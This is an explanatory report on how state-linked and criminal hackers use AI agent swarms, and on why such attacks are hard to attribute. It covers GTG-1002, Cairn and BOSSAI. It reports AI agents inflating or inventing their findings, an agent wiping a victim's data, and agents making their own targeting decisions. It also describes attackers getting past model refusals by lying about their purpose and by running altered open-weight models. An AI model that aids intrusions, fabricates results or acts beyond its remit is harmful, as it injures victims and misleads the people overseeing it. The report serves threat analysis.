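# State and criminal hackers' use of AI agent swarms: the threat and the difficulty of attribution

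## What are agent swarms, and what does attribution mean?

An AI agent swarm is a group of AI programs that split up a job and coordinate their work on it. Since 2025, government hackers and criminals seeking money have both used AI agents to break into computer networks, and some now run dozens of agents at once. Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a break-in. It was already hard before AI, because attackers route their traffic through other people's computers and governments deny what their hackers do. Agents add another problem because investigators have long relied on the habits and mistakes of the person typing the commands, and software now does much of that typing.

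### Models, harnesses, agents and operators

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot open a file or visit a website. Suppose a theatre manager asks a coding tool built on a model to fix a ticket page that keeps failing. The model first outputs a request to read the page's source file. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and feeds the file's contents back to it. The model then outputs a request to run a test, and the cycle continues until the fault is gone or the software reaches a limit.

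The surrounding software, called the harness, gives the model tools and instructions and runs its actions. The model and harness together make an AI agent, a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. The manager, who deployed the agent and set its goal, is the operator. The company that hosts the model is the provider, which can see the requests the model receives. Some agents have no provider, because the developers of open-weight models publish the parameters (the numbers that training produced) and anyone with suitable hardware can run these models privately.

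Unlike older automation, an agent decides its next step as it works. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, relays a distinction that Anthropic engineers Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang draw between agents and "workflows". In a workflow, models follow a path that a programmer fixed beforehand, while in an agent, the model directs the process and its use of tools. Hackers have used fixed scripts for decades. A script that tries one known flaw on a million servers moves on when a server responds unexpectedly, but an agent can read the error message and try something else.

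A single agent works through its steps in order, so the theatre manager could speed things up by using several, with one in charge. Anthropic's *Orchestrator workers* (2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which a central model, the orchestrator, breaks a task into subtasks, delegates them to worker models and combines the results. One worker might go through the payment code while another searches the error logs. The orchestrator then compares their findings and assigns the next round of work. Programmers now do this routinely. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how Anthropic's coding tool gained "agent teams", in which a lead agent delegates to teammates, and notes that developers were already calling such teams swarms.

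### What counts as a swarm

The most useful definition comes from Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco. Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, defines a swarm as "a group of AI agents exhibiting coordinated behavior toward a shared objective". The word implies many agents, Fetterman adds, but sets no rigid count. (The occasion for the definition was an accident: models that OpenAI was training and evaluating had got out onto the public internet.)

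By that test, twelve agents that divide a network among themselves, report to an orchestrator and change course based on each other's findings are a swarm, as are thousands that do the same. Ten thousand copies of one agent are not a swarm if each works alone and never shares a result.

Real systems range from dozens of agents to thousands. Hackers attacked targets in Japan with CyberStrikeAI, a package that used 44 agents, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot sells a model, Kimi K2.5, with an "Agent Swarm" mode that runs about 100 sub-agents. Stanley, in *Operation-Level Security for the Swarm Era*, argues that the packaging is what's new, because what used to take engineering is now a product feature. Fetterman reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous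 open question in mathematics, with roughly 10,000 agents working at the same time over 88 hours.

Fetterman also holds that a swarm's collective activity becomes complex and unpredictable even when each agent is explainable. This is harder to use as a test, because an orchestrator with three workers may be quite predictable and an outside observer has no agreed way to measure the difference. Coordination is the better criterion, but it still takes some evidence to establish, and journalists often use the word "swarm" without that evidence. Dupré (2026), in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree*, uses it for the agents that one hacker sent against more than 100 companies, and the article focuses on how far a single person could reach.

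### Three degrees of automation

Reports use "AI-assisted", "agentic" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably for operations in which people did very different amounts of the work.

At the lowest degree of autonomy, a person does the hacking with help from AI. The model might draft a deceptive email or explain unfamiliar code, and the person decides what to do with the answer. At the middle degree, agents carry out the steps and a person directs them at a few decision points, such as choosing a target or moving from exploring a network to taking data from it. At the highest degree, the operator launches the agents and no person takes part again until the operation ends.

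Both news reports and research papers confuse these degrees. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) uses the lowest degree in its title, but its summary describes five attacks "using AI agents", which would be at least the middle degree. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, writes that models "autonomously attack sites" but also that hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters", which implies that they still supervise the models. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) describes the September 2025 espionage campaign, which used Anthropic's model Claude, as both "fully automated" and having "limited human intervention" in the same sentence. The second description fits the middle degree. The paper's definition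 of "agentic" includes systems that are only partially autonomous, so the word alone doesn't show which degree is meant.

A victim can rarely tell the middle degree from the highest, because someone who approves a step every few hours may leave no sign of it on the network under attack. A claim that no person took part after launch therefore needs evidence from the attacker's side, such as the harness's logs or the provider's records. The number of agents does not show whether a person was involved, since one person can supervise 44 agents and a single agent can run unattended.

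### States and criminals

Security analysts use the term advanced persistent threat (APT) for a skilled, long-lasting hacking group, usually one with ties to a state. Such groups mostly want secrets or a foothold for later sabotage, and their sponsors can fund long operations. Russian intelligence stayed inside the networks of the US Democratic National Committee from July 2015 until at least June 2016, according to *Background to Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections* (2017), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Criminals want money, so their operations need to be profitable. They have smaller budgets and often buy or rent their tools.

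State and criminal hacking overlap. North Korea's hackers steal to fund the state, and Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* describes their style as "financial and military asymmetry", in contrast to China's "industrialized espionage". Some governments hire contractors who also hack for themselves, or tolerate gangs that leave domestic targets alone. In activity that analysts link to Iran, TrendAI (2026), Trend Micro's business-security arm, found a group combining its own tools with a backdoor from a criminal platform. States also pose as individuals. "Guccifer 2.0", who released the stolen Democratic documents, claimed to be an independent Romanian hacker, but ODNI judged that Russian military intelligence was using the persona. States do delegate attacks to outsiders, but Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, concludes that a state is probably behind an attack under narrower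 conditions than people generally assume.

This is why analysts often write "China-aligned" or "state-linked", as TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) does. These terms connect a group with a government's interests but leave open whether the government gave an order.

### The questions attribution asks

Lin's essay for the Hoover Institution, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, uses an invented case to separate several meanings of "Who did it?" Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. A man called George had broken into her machine from Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. Sergey, the head of that group, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior officer in Russia's security service, the FSB. Over dinner two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey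 he was having trouble with some activity at the San Francisco facility, but neither man mentioned computers.

Attribution can mean identifying the machine, the person or the sponsor behind an attack. In this case the machine is Karen's, and behind it the one in Greece, and the person is George. The facts don't settle who the sponsor is. Lin points out that one could make a plausible case for Greece, China, the crime group or Russia, and that no international agreement specifies how to choose between them, so the choice rests partly on policy and politics. Which of the three the victim needs to identify depends on what the victim wants to do. Finding the machine may be enough to stop an attack in progress, but a prosecutor needs George, and a government considering sanctions needs a sponsor. Identifying one can give clues to the next but doesn't establish it, because somebody else may have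 stolen George's login.

Real investigations go through the same levels with uneven success. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a study of a group it named APT1. As Lin recounts, Mandiant tied the group's machines to internet addresses in Shanghai. It also profiled several online personas, but was much less sure of the real names behind them than of its other findings. It concluded with high confidence that the sponsor was Unit 61398 of the Chinese army.

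The name "APT1" refers to a body of activity, and most public attributions work this way. Analysts group intrusions that share targets, infrastructure and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the working habits by which they recognise a hacking group. TrendAI describes identifying a cluster of activity, giving it a temporary name, and only later attributing it to a named group. A company can therefore be right that the same people carried out two attacks without knowing who they are.

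Agents change the second question slightly. If George had used a swarm, he might have typed one instruction and left the agents to do the rest. Lin's definition of the operator already covers this, because it includes a person who presses the keys or otherwise sets the intrusion in motion.

Agents also add two questions. One is which model and harness carried out the attack, a pairing that *Say Shibboleth* (2026) calls the "adversary configuration". A defender can see the requests that arrive and the commands that run on the targeted systems, but not the agent's conversation, so has to infer the configuration. Identifying it only identifies the attacker's tools, which others may use too. Dupré reports that several separate attackers had used the same free tool, Cairn, so an investigator who recognises Cairn can narrow the list of suspects but can't tell which of them is responsible.

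The other question is whose provider account the requests came from. The answer is often more valuable, since an account may come with payment details and a record of the operator's instructions, much as an internet company's subscriber records might lead to Karen. But as with George's login, a thief can use someone else's account. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, there is no provider account.

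### Low, moderate and high confidence

ODNI describes attribution as "a series of judgments": whether the incident was isolated, who probably did it and why, and whether a foreign government ordered or led it. Each judgment can carry its own confidence level, which readers easily mistake for a probability.

The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) distinguishes probability from confidence. Probability is how likely a statement is to be true, and British analysts express it in fixed terms, where "likely" means about 55 to 75 per cent and "almost certain" means about 95 per cent or more. Confidence is how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is. It depends on the information, how rigorously analysts have examined it, and how complex or fast-moving the subject is.

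High confidence generally means good information from several trustworthy sources with little conflict between them, according to *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, a guide from the non-profit Center for Internet Security. The security company Sophos also requires few gaps, few assumptions and a low potential for deception. Both organizations warn that a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but too thin or too poorly corroborated for the top rating. Low confidence means that the evidence is scanty or doubtful. Lee's *Structuring Cyber Threat Intelligence Assessments* gives the example of a company that finds malware on a system and assesses with low confidence that the company was a target, when it may have been a random victim.

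Analysts can agree on a conclusion but differ in how confident they are in it. In January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) all judged that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump's election chances, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The CIA and FBI had high confidence in that judgment, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

In practice the scheme is less clear-cut than the British guidance suggests. Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence officers, found that most agencies shared the three levels but disagreed on the criteria. All put the quality of sources first, but only some also weighed the number of assumptions or the chance of deception. The researchers also doubted that confidence and probability can be fully separated, because the same factors feed both. For example, an analyst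 can say with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another, but it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain with low confidence. Two organisations may therefore use different criteria for a "moderate" rating, and an analyst's reasons for the rating are more informative than the rating itself.

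## How have state-linked hackers used AI agents?

The first known state-linked hacking operation in which AI agents did most of the work was an espionage campaign in September 2025. The hackers used Claude, and Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its own service. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which calls the hackers GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for people it catches abusing AI.

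### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September, within two weeks of the hackers' first confirmed attack, one of Anthropic's automated detection systems flagged activity, and a human investigation followed. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave this account to Congress in December 2025 (hearing transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Over the ten days after the detection, the company traced the operation and banned accounts as it found them. The hackers had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed, but a handful succeeded.

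The hackers had built their own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It followed the orchestrator pattern, with Claude sub-agents carrying out small technical tasks. The hackers lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Graham testified that they used many accounts, with separate instances of the model working on parts of the attacks against different targets. Anthropic does not say how many agents the hackers used, but the agents' coordinated work meets Fetterman's definition of a swarm.

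Anthropic divides the campaign into six stages.

| Stage | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Very little | Chose the targets and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems and looked for weak points, on several targets at once | Reviewed the results |
| Vulnerability discovery | Found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the move to a real break-in |
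| Credential harvesting and lateral movement | Collected logins and worked out which other systems each one opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Data collection | Searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take out of the network |
| Documentation and handoff | Kept records of the whole attack | Apparently passed their access to other teams for longer operations |

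In one example from the same report, agents worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, break in through it and explore the network behind it, while a person spent only two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, agents spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database's contents, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. In a web summary with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

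Anthropic's best-known figure, that the agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, is a rough estimate. The company inferred it from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. The figure also appears to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described that work as the hardest part of the whole system and "human intensive".

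The evidence for automation is stronger. At its peak the framework made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any person could type. The web summary first said thousands per second, and Anthropic corrected it the next day. Klein and Graham both estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a team of about ten.

Anthropic called this the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", but Klein told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute agreed with Klein, saying in The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) that "human orchestration still anchors key elements". Both descriptions fit the middle degree of automation.

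The hackers kept people involved partly because the agents were unreliable. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining logins that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time the agents had saved. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. According to Graham, the agents also introduced no fundamentally new attack techniques. They mostly used open-source programs that security professionals run to test networks, and the hackers' engineering went into connecting those programs to the model.

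### Who was behind GTG-1002?

Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company's November report didn't disclose how it had identified the hackers, as The Star points out. The reasons came out later, in interviews and testimony.

Klein told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that their targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would want. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said the company had other evidence that it could not reveal. Graham gave similar grounds in written testimony, including technical evidence from the network that the hackers used to disguise their access to Claude. He added that the hackers kept to Chinese lunch breaks.

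These clues vary considerably in strength. An overlap in infrastructure can be strong evidence, but Anthropic has not published the overlap, so outsiders can't judge how close the match is. The target list is weaker evidence because many governments would like to spy on technology companies and foreign agencies. The working hours suggest that the operators kept Chinese office hours, but private contractors could do that as well as government employees. The published evidence makes it plausible that the operators were in China, but the case for a state sponsor depends largely on evidence that Anthropic has kept private.

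MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, attributes the campaign more cautiously, to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". The word "nexus", like "China-aligned", leaves open whether the state sponsored the group. MITRE's entry is based on Anthropic's account of the operation, not on a separate investigation.

Anthropic's wording has varied too. Graham told Congress that the Chinese Communist Party had sponsored the group, but in September 2026 the company called the 2025 case a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". The reference was made in passing, so Anthropic may have worded it loosely rather than deliberately weakened its attribution.

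Several security researchers objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its claims. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as internet addresses or files) that let other defenders look for the same attack. He added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same complaint about the missing indicators. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public.

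Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had accelerated compared with ordinary tools, and how often people had to step in. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls the affair "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubts that attackers could get models to do what nobody else can. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its model look powerful, but it also disclosed that hackers had got past its safeguards and that the model's findings were unreliable, both of which reflect badly on its product.

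Publishing the indicators would answer only some of these objections. Security companies could look for the break-ins in their own records and compare the attackers' infrastructure with that of known Chinese groups. They couldn't test the 80 to 90 per cent figure, because the evidence for it is in Anthropic's records of requests to Claude. To answer Easterly's questions, Anthropic would also have to release examples of prompts and failures.

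Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop it was odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose provider was likely to notice, when it could have built something privately. Saade suggested that perhaps the hackers "did want to be seen", as a message to Washington about what China could do. Graham's simpler explanation is that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. This fits the group's behaviour better, since the hackers went to great lengths to disguise their access to Claude.

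China rejected the accusation. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about it on 14 November 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking and fights it under the law. The exchange appears in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). Lin did not address the evidence, little of which was public at the time.

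### The cases Anthropic reported in September 2026

Ten months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a much wider set of operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that hackers increasingly used AI to carry out large parts of attacks, often with people overseeing it. Two of the hacking cases are linked to states, one fairly firmly to Russia and the other more loosely to China.

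In the Russian case, GTG-20006, the hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They were especially interested in Ukrainian officials and in companies that supply military drones. They copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design, including details of an unannounced product. To reach some people indirectly, they compromised at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

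The group used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some agents checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware, and others then reworked it. Normally a new detection slows attackers down because somebody has to rebuild the malware. Anthropic argues that AI has, "at least in theory", shifted this burden onto defenders, but it gives no figures for how quickly or how often the rebuilding worked.

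People made each targeting decision in this operation and otherwise mostly adjusted the instructions behind the automated workflows. A few scheduled jobs, including one that copied data from victims' cloud storage, ran without anybody involved. The operation used agents extensively, but it isn't clear that they formed a swarm. Anthropic mentions several agents but doesn't describe a lead agent that divided a shared task among them.

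Anthropic describes its attribution as "consistent with" public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One operator spoke Russian and had methods and targets that fitted Russian state espionage. The attribution is more guarded than the "high confidence" one of 2025, although the public has more evidence this time. The company published indicators of compromise and notes that Microsoft had described the same hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026.

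The clearest account of a swarm comes from the other case, GTG-10007, where the link to a government is weaker. Anthropic traced it to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates in computing. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

These operators routinely ran what Anthropic calls "agent swarms". A lead agent divided the reconnaissance and the work that follows a break-in among many sub-agents that ran in parallel. The system saved target lists, stolen logins and standing instructions between sessions so that the agents could resume a campaign.

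A separate fleet of thirteen agents ran on a schedule with no person involved. It gathered public material, including US military and government web pages, and another workflow summarised and scored the results in the style of an intelligence report. Because the material was public, this part of the operation was more an example of low-effort intelligence gathering than of hacking.

The group also had agents searching around the clock for unknown flaws in security software and network equipment. In one month, one workflow produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days", flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about. Claude had often overstated its findings in 2025, so some of these may not have been real. But this group told its agents to require evidence, and in its own lab it confirmed several new flaws in a major security product.

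GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The group probed government networks in several regions, and the material it collected matched what Anthropic calls "state intelligence priorities". But its operators worked hands-on only against victims inside China, which would be strange for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but does not name a government as its sponsor. Students who worked for a contractor, or hoped to sell security flaws to one, would fit these facts about as well as a team under government orders.

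Across the hacking cases, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results. It also found that greater AI autonomy didn't necessarily mean greater harm, because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

The same report covers the use of AI for surveillance by people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. In Mali, a single consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to create a data-collection system, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). States can often monitor people in this way without breaking into any computer systems.

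### Groups that use AI mainly as an assistant

Other state-linked hackers use AI heavily without handing the operation to agents. WithSecure, a Finnish security company, describes one such group, GREYVIBE, which has attacked Ukrainian soldiers, officials, businesses and civilians since at least August 2025. WithSecure found signs that the group used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the image generator Ideogram. The hackers used AI to help create pictures for fake websites, write malware and produce the commands they ran after a break-in. WithSecure says human operators issued those commands, and does not describe a coordinated group of agents.

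WithSecure rates the group's sophistication as low to moderate, and its reliance on AI may have hurt it. WithSecure thinks AI probably helped write LegionRelay, one of the group's malware programs. Design flaws in LegionRelay exposed part of the system controlling it, which let the researchers follow the group's activity for an extended period.

This access gave WithSecure a good deal of evidence about the operators. They wrote code comments in Russian, set their computers to Moscow time and kept Moscow working hours over several months. WithSecure has high confidence that the group's activities align with Russian state interests, moderate confidence that the group has ties to cybercrime, and low-to-moderate confidence that its members include current or former criminals. One sign of criminal ties is that the hackers installed cryptocurrency-mining software, which has little use in espionage,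 on a few infected machines.

WithSecure does not settle how the group is related to the Russian government. The government may have absorbed criminals into one of its own teams or given tasks to an independent group, or the two may have formed a mixed team. WithSecure warns that AI could make such questions harder to answer, because a group that keeps rewriting its tools leaves fewer links to its earlier attacks.

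Google sees a similar pattern in most of the state groups it follows. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* summarises the findings in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026). The Iran-backed group APT42 used AI to find email addresses, research targets and translate deceptive messages. Basin Castle, a group with links to China, used it to profile targets, write malware and troubleshoot commands after a break-in. A North Korean group had made AI part of its cryptocurrency thefts. In most of these cases, people directed the attack and used AI to assist them.

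One Chinese group experimented with AI coding tools to build an automated pipeline for breaking into a network and working inside it. SecurityBrief US reports that a China-linked espionage group tried to use Gemini to design a framework that could observe a target's systems, reason about what to do and carry out discovery tasks. Neither account establishes that the system worked or that the group used it against anyone.

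There is some evidence that state-linked hackers have used AI agents in real operations. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers were using autonomous frameworks to explore networks and confirm flaws at scale, and linked some of this activity to suspected Chinese operations against organisations in Asia, according to Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling*. Russian-speaking hackers ran what Google later called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, according to Otto's (2026) *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. Their language alone doesn't connect them to the Russian government.

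### American plans for agentic AI

The United States also intends to adopt agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption", according to *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, which the White House released on 6 March 2026. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets this as a shift towards using autonomous agents for "offensive disruption" as well as defence. The administration also plans incentives for private companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026).

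The strategy gives few practical details. In *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls it "more a statement of goals than a strategy". CSIS welcomes the strategy's more aggressive approach but finds no discussion of how to match resources to the goals. The administration had not yet released its implementation plan when CSIS wrote. The pledge is therefore good evidence of intent but little evidence of what American agencies have already built or used.

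Public cases are a poor basis for comparing how much each country uses AI agents to hack. The Chinese and Russian cases became public because American AI companies monitor their services for misuse and because security companies investigate attacks on Ukraine and other Western partners. An American agency that ran AI agents on its own computers, or with a provider's agreement, would be much less likely to appear in these companies' reports.

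## What have criminals and unidentified attackers done with groups of agents?

Criminals were using AI agents before the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that one person, whom it labelled GTG-2002, had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and then extort them. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

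Claude looked for vulnerable systems, collected logins, moved through the victims' networks and helped decide which files to take. It also used stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The hacker threatened to publish the stolen files, whereas ransomware gangs usually encrypt their victims' files. Some of the demands exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic described a person directing a coding agent. This fits the middle degree of automation, and nothing in the account suggests a swarm. The criminal cases of 2026 involve more agents and, by most accounts, much less human work.

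### The six-hour credential theft

In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it as a base for stealing other people's logins. Investigators from Google's Mandiant traced the operation, and Google Threat Intelligence Group published the case on 8 September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. Its agents scanned for weak points, dealt with errors as they came up and collected thousands of credentials (passwords and the digital keys that programs use) in under six hours.

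Those six hours seem to include the time spent building the framework, since Morris writes in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that the attacker used the chatbot to "build and execute" the campaign in that time. They don't include the earlier break-in, which none of the news accounts attributes to agents. So a person started the operation and designed the system, and the agents then ran one long stage of the operation. The news site CyberInsider reports that the agents worked without continuous human input. It adds that Google's researchers saw no new hacking technique in the case and thought the agents' speed and independence were what mattered.

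News accounts call the framework "multi-agent" but don't give the number of agents or explain how they shared the work, so it is hard to tell whether they meet Fetterman's definition of a swarm.

Google suspects that the attacker wanted money and has said little else about who it was. The attack traffic came from the first victim's internet addresses, so anyone who traced it would have found that victim instead of the attacker, much as investigators in Lin's example would have found Karen. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, predicts in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

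Google also found an exposed server running a separate agentic platform called "Recon". CyberInsider reports that Recon had organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for AI services. A thief could use those credentials to run agents on somebody else's account.

### Attacks on online retailers

In the summer of 2026, researchers began to find criminals who had agents carry out most of a break-in. The Israeli company Gambit Security reported in August that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to get into seven organisations. On 22 September, *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) described a larger case, in which an operator had been attacking online shops since July. Gambit reconstructed the campaign from a recovered staging server, where the operator kept tools and stolen data.

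The operator ran three open-source harnesses against hundreds of retailers, almost entirely unattended. Between 10 and 15 September the harnesses launched 105 attack projects, and at least 27 companies were compromised to some degree. Getting in usually took less than a day and often only a few hours. The operator took at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies and infected the websites of five with skimmers, scripts that copy card details as customers type them. The agents also gained some access to the systems of a major US airline and a Fortune 500 hospitality company.

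Sela is careful about the evidence. Some of it is direct, such as the stolen data on the server and the skimmers that Gambit found on live websites. The rest comes from logs and the agents' own claims of success. Those claims deserve the most suspicion, because Claude often overstated its findings to GTG-1002. This may be one reason victim counts differ slightly. Reuters counts 25 breached companies in a story that Claims Journal ran as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

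The agents also did damage that the operator probably didn't want. In at least one breach, an agent's cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data. A thief who has planted a skimmer needs the shop to stay open, so poor supervision seems a more likely cause than sabotage.

The most prolific of these attackers came to light in October. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had been scanning the internet for control panels of Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates AI agents against a target. Some users had left their panels open to anyone who found them. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) reports more than 20 panels that NorForge considers likely to be malicious, and a considerable number that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers hired to attempt break-ins. Both groups use Cairn in much the same way, so an observer has to judge from the targets and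 the instructions whether anyone gave permission.

One panel belonged to a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents began attacking e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. Their instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. Fagerland told Reuters that the campaign appeared to use both Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He estimated that it cost about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in.

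A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. A hundred of them would take about 2,300 hours if done one at a time, but the campaign had been running for only about 500. On average, the agents must have been working on four or five eventual successes at once, along with many more failures, which is more than a single hacker could have kept up by hand.

Fagerland also thought some of the agents' work was good. In one case, they found no way into a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had taken control of the server behind it. A simple script would have stopped much earlier.

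The damage is less certain. Claims Journal reports that Reuters identified the victims by reviewing the hacker's activity in Cairn, but could not determine how much data the hacker took, if any. Deere had no indication that the intruder had reached sensitive information. SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and Cummins was still investigating a report about a site run by an outside vendor. Two smaller businesses confirmed that they had been hacked, and the remaining victims didn't reply. "More than 100 companies" is therefore a count of websites that agents got into, and getting into a website doesn't necessarily give access to a company's important data.

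According to Claims Journal, one other user of Cairn stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

### BOSSAI's twelve agents

BOSSAI, which the security company Acronis made public on 4 November 2026, is the case with the most detail about the agents themselves. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran twelve agents with different, sometimes overlapping roles. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The agents worked together towards the same break-ins, so they were a swarm in Fetterman's sense.

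They targeted hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, including banks, universities, military systems, gambling sites and Taiwan's emergency services. Acronis confirmed far fewer breaches, at universities and providers of emergency services, where the operator obtained medical data and other personal information.

Much of the operator's trouble came from the models. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them. Several would not continue without proof that the work was legal. Chinese open-weight models refused too, and some responded with lectures on cyber law. The operator fell back on models that ran on private hardware and had been altered so that they would not refuse. These were less capable, and the hardware limited what they could do.

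The agents produced more material than one person could read, and much of it was wrong. Acronis recorded many examples of agents failing or making things up. The operator had also told the agents not to bother him or her, so they made decisions themselves, sometimes poorly for the operator's purposes. For example, they skipped a Honduran military base because they judged it to be out of scope.

BOSSAI's operator saved the time that GTG-1002's hackers had spent checking Claude's work, but lost some control over what the agents attacked. BOSSAI had weaker models as well as a lack of supervision, so this case alone can't show how much each contributed to the loss of control.

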